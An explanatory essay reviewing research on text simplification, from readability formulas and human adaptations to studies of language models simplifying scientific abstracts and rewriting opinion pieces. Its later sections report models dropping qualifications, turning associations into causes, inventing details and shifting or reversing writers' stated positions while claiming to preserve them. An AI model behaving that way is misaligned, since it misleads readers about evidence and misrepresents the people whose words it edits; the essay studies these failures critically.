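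Anderson and Davison mainly object that a correlation does not establish a cause. Books with long sentences and rare words are often about difficult subjects, so counting those features can help a librarian sort books that nobody has edited to fit the formula, but shortening the sentences does not make the subject easier. The published figures can mislead even when the formula is used only for sorting. In one study covering a very wide range of texts, such features accounted for 80 to 85 percent of the variation in pupils' results. When other researchers repeated the study with only seventh-graders and texts suited to them, the figure was 20 to 40 percent.

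### Why "because" helps

Readers can often supply a missing reason themselves, but sometimes more than one reason fits. Anderson and Davison give the example "I moved the switch. The lights went off." Moving the switch may have turned the lights off, or the lights may have failed first and the speaker moved the switch to try to get them back on.

They also report a 1980 study in which Irwin found that fifth-graders and college students understood cause and effect better when such texts contained an explicit connecting word, even though the word made the sentences longer. In a later experiment by Irwin and Pulver, younger children had more trouble when the "because" clause came first. A good simplifier might therefore move the reason to the end of the sentence, but it would still count against the score.

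*On the Failure of Readability Formulas to Define Readable Texts* (Davison and Kantor, 1982) compared four texts, written mainly for adults, with versions adapted for less skilled readers. Some changes, such as splitting complex sentences, seemed to be made to fit readability formulas, and some of these made the text harder to understand. Other changes, such as putting ideas in a more logical order or allowing for what readers already knew, could not have been made for the score alone. The adaptations worked best when the adaptor behaved like a conscientious writer. Davison and Kantor based these findings on a close reading of the four pairs of texts. They did not test the texts on readers, and they called for experiments.

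### A hippo's reasons

Green and Olsen (1986), in *Preferences for and Comprehension of Original and Readability-Adapted Materials*, tested two picture books on 58 second-graders in Illinois. Textbook publishers had adapted both books for schools.

One of the books is about Little Hippo, whose herd fusses over him. In the original, he wakes up cross, refuses his lily pads and corn, and complains, "I wish the hippos wouldn't watch everything I do." The adaptor replaced this with "I don't want anyone to take care of me." Both passages have 24 words, but the second has half as many that aren't on a standard list of easy words. The original hippo wants some privacy, as most seven-year-olds sometimes do. The new one rejects food and care altogether, which makes him seem ungrateful or irrational, though nobody at the publisher was trying to change children's opinion of him.

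The other book is about Benjy, a dog who hates sleeping in a doghouse made from a barrel. At the end, the children fill the barrel with earth and plant strawberries in it, so Benjy knows he will never have to sleep there again. The adaptor kept the statement that Benjy knows this but cut the strawberries, so readers can't tell how he knows.

Each child compared the original and adapted versions of the first half of one story, and answered questions about the other story after reading one version of it. Those who read an original answered 55 percent of the questions correctly, and those who read an adaptation answered 56 percent correctly. Thirty-three children liked the original better and 20 the adaptation, although they called the original harder twice as often as the adaptation. Among the weakest readers, whom simplification is supposed to help most, 13 preferred the original and 5 the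 adaptation.

Green and Olsen concluded that adapting such books is pointless at best, a stronger claim than their evidence supports. With two stories and so few children, they could easily have missed a modest benefit. About half the children also gave inconsistent answers about their preferences. Still, the adaptations removed some of the motives from the stories, and the children who read them did not understand noticeably more.

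### What second-language readers gained

The case for simplification is stronger for people reading a foreign language. Ross, Long and Yano (1991), in *Simplification or Elaboration?*, gave 13 English passages to 483 Japanese college students. They randomly distributed three versions within each class: the original, a simplified text, and an "elaborated" text, which keeps most of the hard language but explains it.

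In one example, a boy named Paco falls asleep in class because he works at night to support his family. The simplified version has three short sentences with no "because", and replaces "support" with "make money for". The elaborated version is one long sentence that keeps "support" but adds "to earn money", so that a learner can guess its meaning. It also uses "so" to show the reason.

The students answered 30 multiple-choice questions. The scores below allow for small differences in the groups' knowledge of English grammar.

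| Version | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Total words | Score out of 30 | Inference score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8 | 1,563 | 18.33 | 0.48 |
| Simplified | 7.5 | 1,614 | 19.48 | 0.51 |
| Elaborated | 14.0 | 2,458 | 18.88 | 0.66 |

Simplification raised the score by a little over one question in thirty. The gain is small for a drop of five grade levels, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. The score for the elaborated version fell between the other two and did not differ reliably from either. Its readers had over 50 percent more text to read in the same 70 minutes, so the comparison was somewhat unfair.

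Readers of the elaborated texts did best on questions that required an inference, and simplification hardly helped. This fits the idea that simplifiers remove details that readers use to draw conclusions. But only two such questions passed the researchers' checks, so a single odd question could have produced the result. The library record for *The Effects of Simplified and Elaborated Texts on Foreign Language Reading Comprehension* (Yano, 1994) also lists 483 Japanese students, so it presumably describes the same experiment and doesn't independently confirm the result.

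A later experiment found a clearer benefit. Forty-eight second-language learners each read nine texts, some authentic and some simplified to beginning or intermediate level. They understood the beginning-level texts best, even after the researchers adjusted for their English, their general reading ability and what they already knew about the subject. They also read these texts faster, but that difference disappeared after the same adjustments.

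Tests like these can miss part of what simplification removes. Fair questions must cover only things that appear in every version, so a detail that the simplifier removed cannot lower anyone's score. Comprehension questions also don't measure the vocabulary that learners may miss. Ross and colleagues point out that students who never meet an unfamiliar word will not learn it, which defeats one purpose of a language lesson. Someone reading a safety notice isn't trying to learn new words and may be much better off with the simple version.

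Elaboration does not suit everyone either. Elaborators often repeat a noun where a pronoun would do. But repeated nouns and verbs lowered comprehension, according to a finding cited by Buell (2019) in a discussion of the "easy read" documents that British organisations produce for people with intellectual disabilities.

### Rewriting for meaning

Some editors have made texts easier by asking what confused readers. Anderson and Davison describe a 1984 experiment in which Beck and colleagues revised two school stories. They replaced unclear pronouns, explained unfamiliar ideas and spelled out how events were connected. The revisions raised the estimated reading level by one grade, yet both skilled and less skilled third-graders remembered the central events better.

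When Charrow and Charrow shortened the words and sentences in the instructions that judges read to juries, listeners remembered no more than before, and sometimes less. They then rewrote the instructions around the main points. In one original sentence, a person's negligence must "contribute as a proximate cause of the injury". In the new version, the person "actually helped cause his own injury". Both sentences have 17 words and the readability scores barely changed, but people could recall and explain the revised instructions significantly better.

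## What facts and qualifications change when models simplify informational texts?

Early simplification programs followed fixed rules and often produced clumsy sentences, but they usually kept the facts. By contrast, according to *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025), neural models often write perfectly fluent sentences, and their remaining errors are mostly factual.

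### Kinds of error

Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025), in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, use sets of facts to separate a simplifier's errors from legitimate cuts and explanations. Let S be the facts in the source text, G the facts in the generated version, and I the facts that are important for the purpose of the simplification. Then:

- lost content = facts in both S and I that are missing from G
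- out-of-scope content = facts in G that are not in I
- clarification = facts in both G and I that are missing from S

Only lost content and out-of-scope content count as errors. Leaving out an unimportant fact is fine, and so is adding a definition the reader needs.

The full typology has 14 types of error, from stray punctuation to invented facts. Ten annotators applied it to sentences from scientific abstracts that language-model systems had simplified for a shared research task in 2024. The table gives the shares for four types. The examples are model outputs from other studies, the first three from *Translate or Simplify First* (Dahan, Toledano and colleagues, 2026) and the last from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025).

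| Error | Share of 2,659 annotations | Source text | Model's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission of important content | 20% | "only one study" | "a study" |
| Unsupported addition | 16% | animals "changing color in changing environments" | animals change colour "to blend into their surroundings" |
| Contradiction of the source, including wrong substitutions | 14% | "crawled" | "rowed" |
| Overgeneralisation | 12% | aspirin led to more blood clots than enoxaparin within 90 days, in patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis | "enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after such operations |

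In the French substitution, "a rampé" (crawled) and "a ramé" (rowed) differ by one letter. The omission is just as small, but replacing "only one study" with "a study" removes the warning that the evidence is thin.

In the sentence about animals, the model added a purpose, left out the snowshoe hare and replaced "the cephalopod family" with octopuses. Vendeville and colleagues would call the last change overspecification. The source gave no reason for the colour change. The one the model added is plausible, and it is right for a stoat turning white in winter, but octopuses and squid also change colour to signal. Medical explanations carry the same risk. In *PERCS* (2025), a set of medical summaries for different kinds of reader, experts check separately for wrong definitions, wrong synonyms and wrong background information.

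The annotators found at least one error in 69 percent of cases, but this rate does not describe today's chatbots. Some of the errors were trivial, and 5 percent of the annotations recorded random strings of words or numbers, which current models rarely produce. The annotators also agreed little with one another. When five of them labelled the same 104 sentences, their agreement was 0.02 for factual errors and 0.26 for errors of simplification, such as omission and overgeneralisation, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is partly because the error types overlap. Vendeville and colleagues illustrate both overgeneralisation and lost content with the same sentence, in which "insects like bees and butterflies" becomes "insects".

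### Additions in an English-French study

Dahan and colleagues studied models that both simplify text and translate it between English and French. They tried five ways of giving the instructions, such as asking for both tasks at once or asking for a translation first and a simplification in a second prompt. They also checked 500 English outputs for errors, all produced by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, from French medical and Wikipedia sentences.

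Of the 61 errors found, 41 were additions. In another ten, the model translated the sentence but hardly simplified it. Six outputs changed the meaning outright, and four carried over a mistake from an earlier step. Asking the model to translate and simplify in a single prompt produced 23 errors in 100 outputs, while translating first and simplifying in a separate prompt produced 6.

The rare errors could be the most dangerous. One reference text says that amoxicillin is an alternative to another antibiotic for treating pneumonia outside hospital. The model's version replaces pneumonia with urinary tract infections. The new sentence reads well, and common automatic similarity measures would give it a high score.

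The finding about additions is weaker than it looks, because the researchers compared each output with a human simplification and not with the French source text. Any detail that the human editor cut but the model kept would count as an addition. In one of their examples, the model's output includes the detail that a heart-rate recording "is done when the mother arrives in the delivery room". The human version lacks this detail, but it is the sort a medical abstract would contain, so the model may have translated it from the source.

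Other raters in the same project compared the outputs with the source texts. Across all sets of instructions, their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 reached at most 1.28 for added information and 1.74 for removed information. So omissions were probably more common than additions relative to the source, although additions dominated relative to a human simplification.

### How one trial becomes a general rule

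Scientific findings come with limits on who took part, for how long and under what conditions. A simplifier can remove these limits in small steps, each of which makes the sentence easier. Here is an invented example:

1. The drug reduced symptoms in 60 of the 100 adults in this 12-week trial.
2. The drug reduced symptoms in this trial.
3. The drug reduced symptoms.
4. The drug reduces symptoms.
5. Patients should take the drug.

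When a model simplifies the result of a drug trial, it first removes the numbers, because many readers find them hard. It then cuts "in this trial" because the phrase seems obvious. The past tense still suggests that the sentence is about the people in the trial, but changing "reduced" to "reduces" makes it a claim about anyone who takes the drug. Finally, the model turns the claim into advice, although the researchers may have had good reasons not to give any.

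Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether summaries by ten models turned limited claims into generics (statements about a whole category without a word like "some" or "most"), past tense into present, or description into advice. They collected 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles from leading journals, and coded whether each text contained at least one of these three kinds of broad claim.

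Models can drop important details when they simplify a study's conclusions. One study concluded that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 model called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the dose, the comparison with a placebo, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index.

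Another summary changed the tense and, more seriously, turned an association into a cause. Researchers had found that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes in women who had had diabetes during pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". But an association can exist because healthier women differ in other ways.

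Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad claim. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one when the prompt only asked for a summary and when it also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
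| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made every model in the table except Claude more likely to produce summaries with broad claims. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. Alternatively, the request may have led to longer summaries, which had more chances to include a broad claim, and one was enough for a summary to be counted. The prompt also did not tell the models to keep the past tense or the limits of the study, so a model could follow it as worded and still write "reduces". Lowering the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing words, did reduce the number of broad claims.

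The same counts show that the broadening happened mostly in medicine. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already contained a broad claim. When the researchers asked four older models for summaries of these abstracts, without further instructions, 83 to 91 of each model's summaries contained one. There was little room for an increase, but the similar numbers also suggest that the models write about clinical trials the way many scientists write about other research. Leading medical journals tend to prefer the past tense, which the models often did not use.

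Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, which summarises research for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, but the odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in a model's summary as in an expert's. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the models' rate of broad claims was less than 4.85 times the experts' rate. If 20 percent of the experts' summaries had contained such a claim, for example, about 55 percent of the models' would have. The experts also set a high standard for comparison, since they have less reason to exaggerate than university press offices do.

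Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the evidence supported the broader claims, so some of those claims may be true. Many of the summaries they counted still contained a hedge such as "suggests". But a person who asks for a summary wants to know what the paper concluded, and "the drug works" is a different conclusion from "the drug worked in these patients".

### Do newer models still do this?

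Nobody seems to have repeated the count on models released in 2026, so it is unclear whether the rates have fallen. In the 2025 study, newer models mostly did worse than older ones, but Claude did well throughout and ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o, so there was no steady trend to extrapolate from.

In a later study, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, how best to report a statistically significant result of medium size. Only 6 percent of the people chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose it in 52 percent of its runs, with the explanation that hedging can "dilute the message". DeepSeek, like most of the people, usually preferred "This study suggests". This evidence is indirect because the study tested stated preferences rather than summaries, but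 ChatGPT-5's preference is consistent with the earlier errors.

Peters and colleagues also found that wording affects how broadly readers interpret a finding. People and models rated 18 real findings, each in several wordings, on a five-point scale from applying only to the people studied to applying to everyone. Putting a finding in the past tense lowered the rating by about a third of a point. Psychologists and biomedical researchers interpreted generic statements more narrowly than laypeople did. A scientist may therefore assume unstated limits when reading "statins reduce heart attacks", while the intended readers of a simplified version are less likely to do so.

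In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-5 often identified weak or conflicting evidence but also frequently overstated conclusions. When asked whether a shoulder operation helps people with muscular dystrophy, it noted that there were no randomised trials but still answered "yes" instead of "no evidence". The paper tested question answering, so the rate of such errors could differ in summaries.

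*No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports a more favourable result. It tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 on summarising an expert consensus on rehabilitation after knee injuries, and found their summaries about as good as the experts'. But a consensus document already consists largely of general recommendations, so a model has few chances to turn a single result into a rule.

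Scientists themselves broaden some claims when they write abstracts. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section, at least in some fields. The test used one model and a few journals from a single publisher. Still, chatbots often cannot get past a paywall, and a summary based only on the abstract relies on a less cautious account of the findings than the full paper gives.

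### Comparisons with human simplifications

The errors above do not show that people would do better. Qiang and colleagues had three graduate students compare GPT-4o's simplifications with human ones for 100 sentences, 100 whole documents and 100 examples of rewriting that only simplifies the grammar. On average, the raters preferred the model's version overall for 59 of the sentences, 64 of the documents and 85 of the grammar-only examples.

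The raters judged GPT-4o's version more faithful than the human version in 59 of 100 sentences but only 52 of 100 documents, which is practically a tie. They also found the human sentences simpler more often than the model's. None of the raters was a native speaker of English, which makes them good judges of what a learner finds easy but perhaps less likely to notice when a word like "only" has been dropped.

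Crowd workers wrote the human sentences in that comparison, but models have also outscored experts. In the PLABA project, biomedical experts wrote plain-language versions of abstracts. Raters compared these with the output of competing systems, without knowing which was which. The best system in 2023 scored higher than the experts for both completeness and faithfulness.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) notes that such results have led many researchers to think models have largely solved summarisation. Studies have found that readers often prefer models' summaries, and that these contain fewer invented facts than the human summaries in standard test sets. The paper warns against relying on models as judges, because they may favour their own output. That objection does not apply to the human raters above, but a general rating for faithfulness could easily miss the changes that Peters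 and Chin-Yee found by looking for them. When "reduced" becomes "reduces", the sentence still contains no invented fact and is about the right drug.

In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from various sciences preferred the model's version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. The researchers still had experts edit the outputs afterwards, partly because some of them had become less precise when an everyday phrase replaced a technical term such as "NP-hard".

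Models also save time. According to studies cited in *ReLay* (2026), a medical writer needs more than 165 minutes on average to write one plain-language summary, and a model can cut drafting time by over 40 percent. Because the work takes so long, many papers will never have a human-written summary. For those papers, the realistic alternative to a slightly overconfident model-written summary may be an abstract that most patients can't follow.

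### What readers understood

In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues at Google tested readers' understanding directly, rather than their preferences. They randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original texts, versions simplified by Google's Gemini, or both. The 31 short texts covered six subjects, including medicine, law and finance, and participants did not see texts from a field in which they had a background.

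The team used other Gemini models to improve the prompt over 824 rounds. One model scored each output for readability, and another split the source into individual claims and checked for losses, additions and distortions. The scoring deducted 4 points for an invented fact, 2 for a missing claim and only 1 for a loss of specificity. The researchers chose these weights by judgment, and most people would probably agree that inventing a fact is worse than being vague. But the weights also put only a small penalty on the kind of change that Peters and Chin-Yee worry about.

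People who could look at the text while answering got 48.2 percent of the multiple-choice questions right with the simplified versions and 44.3 percent with the originals. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles, 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 for law. The overall gain was about the same when people had to answer from memory.

This is good evidence that simplification by a model can help. The researchers wrote the questions from the original texts without seeing Gemini's versions, so Gemini's readers could get a question wrong if it had dropped the fact they needed. Participants were paid survey-takers with little reason to try hard, and someone reading about their own diagnosis might gain more. But each text had only two questions, which cannot cover every qualification in it. Scores on some questions fell after simplification, and the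 study was too small to determine whether chance or distortion was the cause.

The biggest improvement in understanding was on a passage about a lung disease that combines scarring with emphysema. Gemini explained the hard terms, and the share of people who could say what happens to the lungs rose by 38 percentage points. But Gemini also changed the description of the disease from "increasingly recognized" to "becoming more common". That may have led readers to think the disease was spreading, when doctors may only have been recognising it more often.

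Simplification also made people more confident in their answers. Confidence rose clearly even in literature and biology, where the study does not report a gain in accuracy. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor substitute for a test of comprehension. Confidence can also mislead readers, who may be less inclined to check the original when the simplified version feels clear.

### Who needs the missing detail?

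Vendeville and colleagues define omission errors relative to a set of important facts, which changes with the reader. They point out that someone simplifying a scientific paper for language learners might drop technical details that a non-expert trying to understand the research would need.

Which omissions matter in the dulaglutide summary, for example, depends on the reader. A student who only wants to know what the drug is for doesn't need the dose, and might find the rest easier to remember without it. A doctor about to prescribe the drug needs the dose. The parents of a teenager who may take it for years should know that the trial lasted 26 weeks, and a patient hoping to lose weight needs the remark about body mass index, which a doctor treating only blood sugar might skip. No single short version suits all these readers, and a model given the abstract and the instruction "simplify this"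 has no information about which of them is asking.

The evidence on legal texts is thinner, with only five of them in Google's study, but the problem is easy to see in a contract. Suppose a lease contains this invented clause:

> The tenant shall not sublet the premises without the landlord's prior written consent, which shall not be unreasonably withheld.

A model could reasonably simplify the subletting clause to "You can't sublet unless your landlord agrees in writing." Somebody who is comparing flats and has no plans to sublet needs nothing more from the clause, and the shorter sentence leaves them more attention for the rent. But a tenant who has found a subletter and been refused outright needs the last five words of the original. They are the only part of the clause that protects the tenant, who will probably take the refusal as final without them.

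## Do model rewrites change the position a writer takes?

The tenant in that example loses an argument with a landlord because five words are missing. Equally small changes to an opinion piece can alter what the writer is arguing for. Several research teams have tested this, and all found that models change the positions people take in their writing, but the direction of the change varied. In one experiment the essays became more neutral, in another the writers came across as more extreme, and in a third the models tended to push posts towards one side of an issue. The results probably differ partly because the researchers gave the models different tasks.

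### Essays about money and happiness

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" The researchers randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, however they liked.

Twenty-seven of the 55 were heavy users, who had the model write much of the essay. The other 28 used it for information or advice, or hardly at all. A larger model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay's answer as yes, no or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among the heavy users than among the people who wrote without a model. This increase is relative, so if 40 in 100 of the unaided essays had been neutral, for example, about 68 in 100 of the heavy users' essays would have been.

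The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but people decided how much to use it. Someone with no firm opinion about money may be more willing to let a model write the essay, and would have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem, but the 68.9 percent figure leaves out the light users. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge on their project page that the results depend on this choice.

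They also conclude that the generated essays fail to convey what people thought, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The questionnaire before the essay covered AI and writing habits, not money and happiness, so there is no record of people's earlier opinions to compare with the essays.

The published transcripts make it even less clear whether the model caused the essays' neutrality. One heavy user told the model to argue that people need money for their basic needs but that it cannot bring true happiness by itself. The researchers present the resulting essay as an example of a neutral one. Another user asked for an "objective" opening, then a "subjective" passage, then one that did justice to both. Both users had asked for balance. But the first had begun by asking for ideas, and the model's list included the point that money matters less once people have met their basic needs, so the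 model may have supplied the thesis that the user then told it to defend.

Neutrality is also hard to define. One person who wrote alone argued that money can lead to happiness, but only when it meets real needs such as food and medical care. That essay could be classified as a yes or as neutral, and the result depends on GPT-4o applying the same standard to essays in very different styles.

### Eighty-six essays about self-driving cars

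The second part of the study is closer to ordinary editing because it starts from finished drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote newspaper-style opinion pieces for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on each draft, and the student revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to compare the models' changes with the students'.

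The models changed the essays far more than the students did. The researchers measured this partly by turning each essay into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, though how well such lists do this is disputed. By this measure, the students' revisions were small and went in many directions, while the models' revisions were large and went mostly in the same direction.

The essays themselves are easier to interpret. One student thought self-driving cars were a bad idea, and this is how the verdict at the end of the essay changed:

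| Version | Verdict on self-driving cars |
|---|---|
| Student's draft | "more of a hindrance to society than a help" |
| Student's own revision | the same words |
| GPT-5 mini, told to revise for grammar | "likely to be more of a hindrance than a help in the near term" |
| GPT-5 mini, told to rewrite at a similar length | they "present serious trade-offs" |
| GPT-5 mini, told to revise | their risks "outweigh the advantages" |

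The grammar revision added two hedges unrelated to grammar. It also added a recommendation for "cautious, well-regulated testing" of the cars, although the student had wanted the time and energy spent on ordinary cars and better driver education instead.

In another essay, a student who was wary of self-driving cars listed points on both sides and ended by saying that they would not buy one. After reading the expert's comments, the student argued that society should not popularise the cars at all. GPT-5 mini's general revision of the original draft moved in the opposite direction. In it, the student still declines to buy a self-driving car but says "I support the continued development and careful integration" of the technology.

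The paper describes such changes as frequent but doesn't count the altered conclusions. The essays printed in full can't be used to estimate how common the changes are either, because they illustrate different kinds of student writing and are not a random sample.

The results also depend on the instructions. The paper's prompt for "minimal edits" was "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which is not a request for minimal edits. In the main analysis of grammar edits, the models also received the expert's comments, which dealt with claims and evidence as well as wording, so they had some reason to change the argument. Without the comments, the grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5 mini moved the essays only about a third as far. Most people who ask a chatbot to fix their grammar don't attach an expert's critique, so the smaller figure is probably closer to everyday use.

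All 86 essays are about a single new technology, self-driving cars. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the revisions moved towards supporting it. This could reflect a bias towards technology or positive wording, or something specific to the debate about these cars. The shift is not the general pull towards neutrality that the essays about money seemed to show.

The third part of the study concerns reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2026. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that had one review by a person and one that a detection program attributed to a model. The models' reviews commented less on clarity and more on reproducibility and on whether a method would work at a larger scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average score was 4.43, compared with 4.13 for people's reviews. The paper's abstract describes this difference as a full point,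 but it is 0.3. A reviewer who has a model write the whole review gets a different judgement as well as different prose. But this evidence concerns generated reviews, and a model may change the judgement less if the reviewer writes an opinion and asks the model to polish it.

### More extreme, not more neutral

A larger experiment avoids most of these problems, and its results are close to the opposite. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) gave 1,501 British adults three political propositions each, drawn at random from a pool of 100 on subjects such as immigration, healthcare and climate policy. For each proposition, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph.

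Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then received the rating, the list or the paragraph, and wrote a paragraph of its own. The writer could edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones a model had helped write.

When people wrote with AI, human judges rated them 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, 7.8 points more confident, and slightly less open to changing their minds. The same people also wrote without AI, so differences between heavy and light users cannot explain the results. The writing covered 100 topics, and all three models had broadly similar effects.

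The gain in apparent confidence varied a good deal around the average. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded unusually unsure gained 18.3 points, while those who already sounded confident gained 2.6. A reader of the AI versions would therefore have more trouble telling the unsure writers from the confident ones.

The 4.5 points also come from a mixture of tasks, some of which are not rewriting. A model given only a person's agreement rating for a proposition, such as 70 out of 100, has to invent the reasons. Across 20 of the rating scales, including ones for clarity and emotion, the model's paragraphs differed from the writers' own by an average of 10.5 points when it had only the agreement rating, 6.0 when it was told to improve the full paragraph, and 4.8 when it was told to rewrite it. So a person who pastes in a finished paragraph probably comes across as more extreme by less than 4.5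 points.

Writers changed the AI paragraph in only 23 percent of cases, usually very slightly, and preferred it to their own in 63 percent. Just over half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better. They may have been right, since readers judge an unaided paragraph by its prose, and a person with firm views can write hesitantly simply because writing is difficult. Some of what the study counts as distortion could therefore be a correction. But most writers said they would not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme, and it's unlikely that they all noticed when it did.

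In a follow-up, some writers had to acknowledge a warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, but they edited no more than the others. The researchers also gave the models a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance. The effect was between 6 and 8 points with or without the instruction, and the difference could be due to chance.

This result may differ from the one for the essays about money because of what the model was told. Röttger and colleagues always told it which side the writer was on, and it argued that side fluently. Many people in the money experiment seem to have entered only a question, and chatbots tend to survey both sides of a contested question when given no other instructions. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits both results.

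### Scoring an opinion from 0 to 1

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour one side when they rewrite texts, which is different from making everyone sound more certain. They asked nine models to improve short posts from Twitter (now X) on abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. They also had the models turn single-sentence arguments into posts. These arguments covered abortion and seven new topics, including gun control, nuclear energy and the death penalty, bringing the total to 13 topics.

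Every model was told to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning". One request asked for a "more polished version". Another was "Make the following post more engaging", which encourages stronger wording and so works against the instruction. Such requests are still realistic, since LinkedIn offered a button for improving posts for more than two years before dropping it in 2026.

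To measure any change, the researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour):

1. An embedding model turns every human post on a topic into a list of numbers.
2. The researchers average the lists for the posts that people had labelled "in favour", and do the same for the posts labelled "against". This gives two reference points.
3. They calculate how similar a new text is to each reference point. If a is its similarity to the "in favour" point, b its similarity to the "against" point and k a scaling factor, the score is e^(ka) ÷ (e^(ka) + e^(kb)). A text equally similar to both scores 0.5.
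4. They repeat this with five embedding models and average the scores, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

The bias of an edit is the new score minus the old one. For example, one poster joked that wanting a better world must make feminists ugly, and the post scored 0.70. The rewrite by Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, describes the writer as "unapologetically beautiful" and scores 0.97, so the bias of the edit is 0.27.

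The combined score put about 87 percent of the Twitter posts and 90 percent of the arguments on the correct side. That is accurate enough for averages over hundreds of posts, but individual scores can be odd. One post counted as against atheism comes from someone worried about becoming a vicar because people keep asking. It scores 0.23, while a more cheerful version with a request for prayers scores 0.06. The cheerful version is more religious, but neither contains an argument about atheism.

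### Which side the models favoured

When Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, rewrote the Twitter posts to improve them, the average score moved towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. The other models mostly showed similar patterns. The shifts towards feminism, abortion rights and gun control fit the common finding that language models lean left. But Gemma also made posts more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. A left-wing bias can't explain the shift towards Trump, but a habit of turning complaints into praise might.

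Tsirtsis and colleagues left rewrites that crossed the middle of the scale out of their main analysis because they assumed that few people would publish a post that contradicted their own views. They report those cases separately, and some of the rates are surprisingly high. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that changed sides for Gemma and for GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study. Gun control and the death penalty come from the arguments, and the other topics from Twitter.

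| Topic | Gemma: against to in favour | Gemma: in favour to against | Luna: against to in favour | Luna: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 0.6 |
| Gun control | 31.6 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 0.6 |
| Death penalty | 0.3 | 21.8 | 1.6 | 11.2 |
| Atheism | 1.3 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Donald Trump | 7.7 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

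Luna changed the writer's position less often than Gemma on every topic in the table. On feminism, gun control and the death penalty, its changes were less lopsided than Gemma's but mostly went in the same direction. On atheism, Luna showed no sign of Gemma's tendency.

Some reversals come from missed sarcasm. One poster wrote that ice cracking in summer was "SO ALARMING" and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral 3 8B, from the French company Mistral, rewrote the alarm as sincere and removed the hashtag, and the score rose from 0.21 to 0.97. In other cases the model seems to have replaced an unpleasant opinion with a pleasant one. One poster asked whether the country was "so desperate" that it would consider a woman over 60 as president. Qwen3 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, changed this to a question about whether people are "ready to embrace the power of experience".

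These two rewrites clearly reverse the writer's view, but the percentages in the table depend on the scoring. Random scoring errors would push posts in both directions, so they cannot easily explain why 61 percent of Gemma's rewrites of anti-feminist posts changed sides and almost none of the others did. A systematic error could explain this if, for instance, supporters of a cause wrote more politely than its opponents, because any polite rewrite would then look more supportive.

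The researchers partly checked for this by telling Gemma that it held conservative or liberal views. The scores moved in the expected directions, so they do respond to politics. But this does not show that a perfectly faithful rewrite would score the same as its source text. To test that, the researchers would need people to polish the same posts or judge the models' versions, and they recommend involving people in future work.

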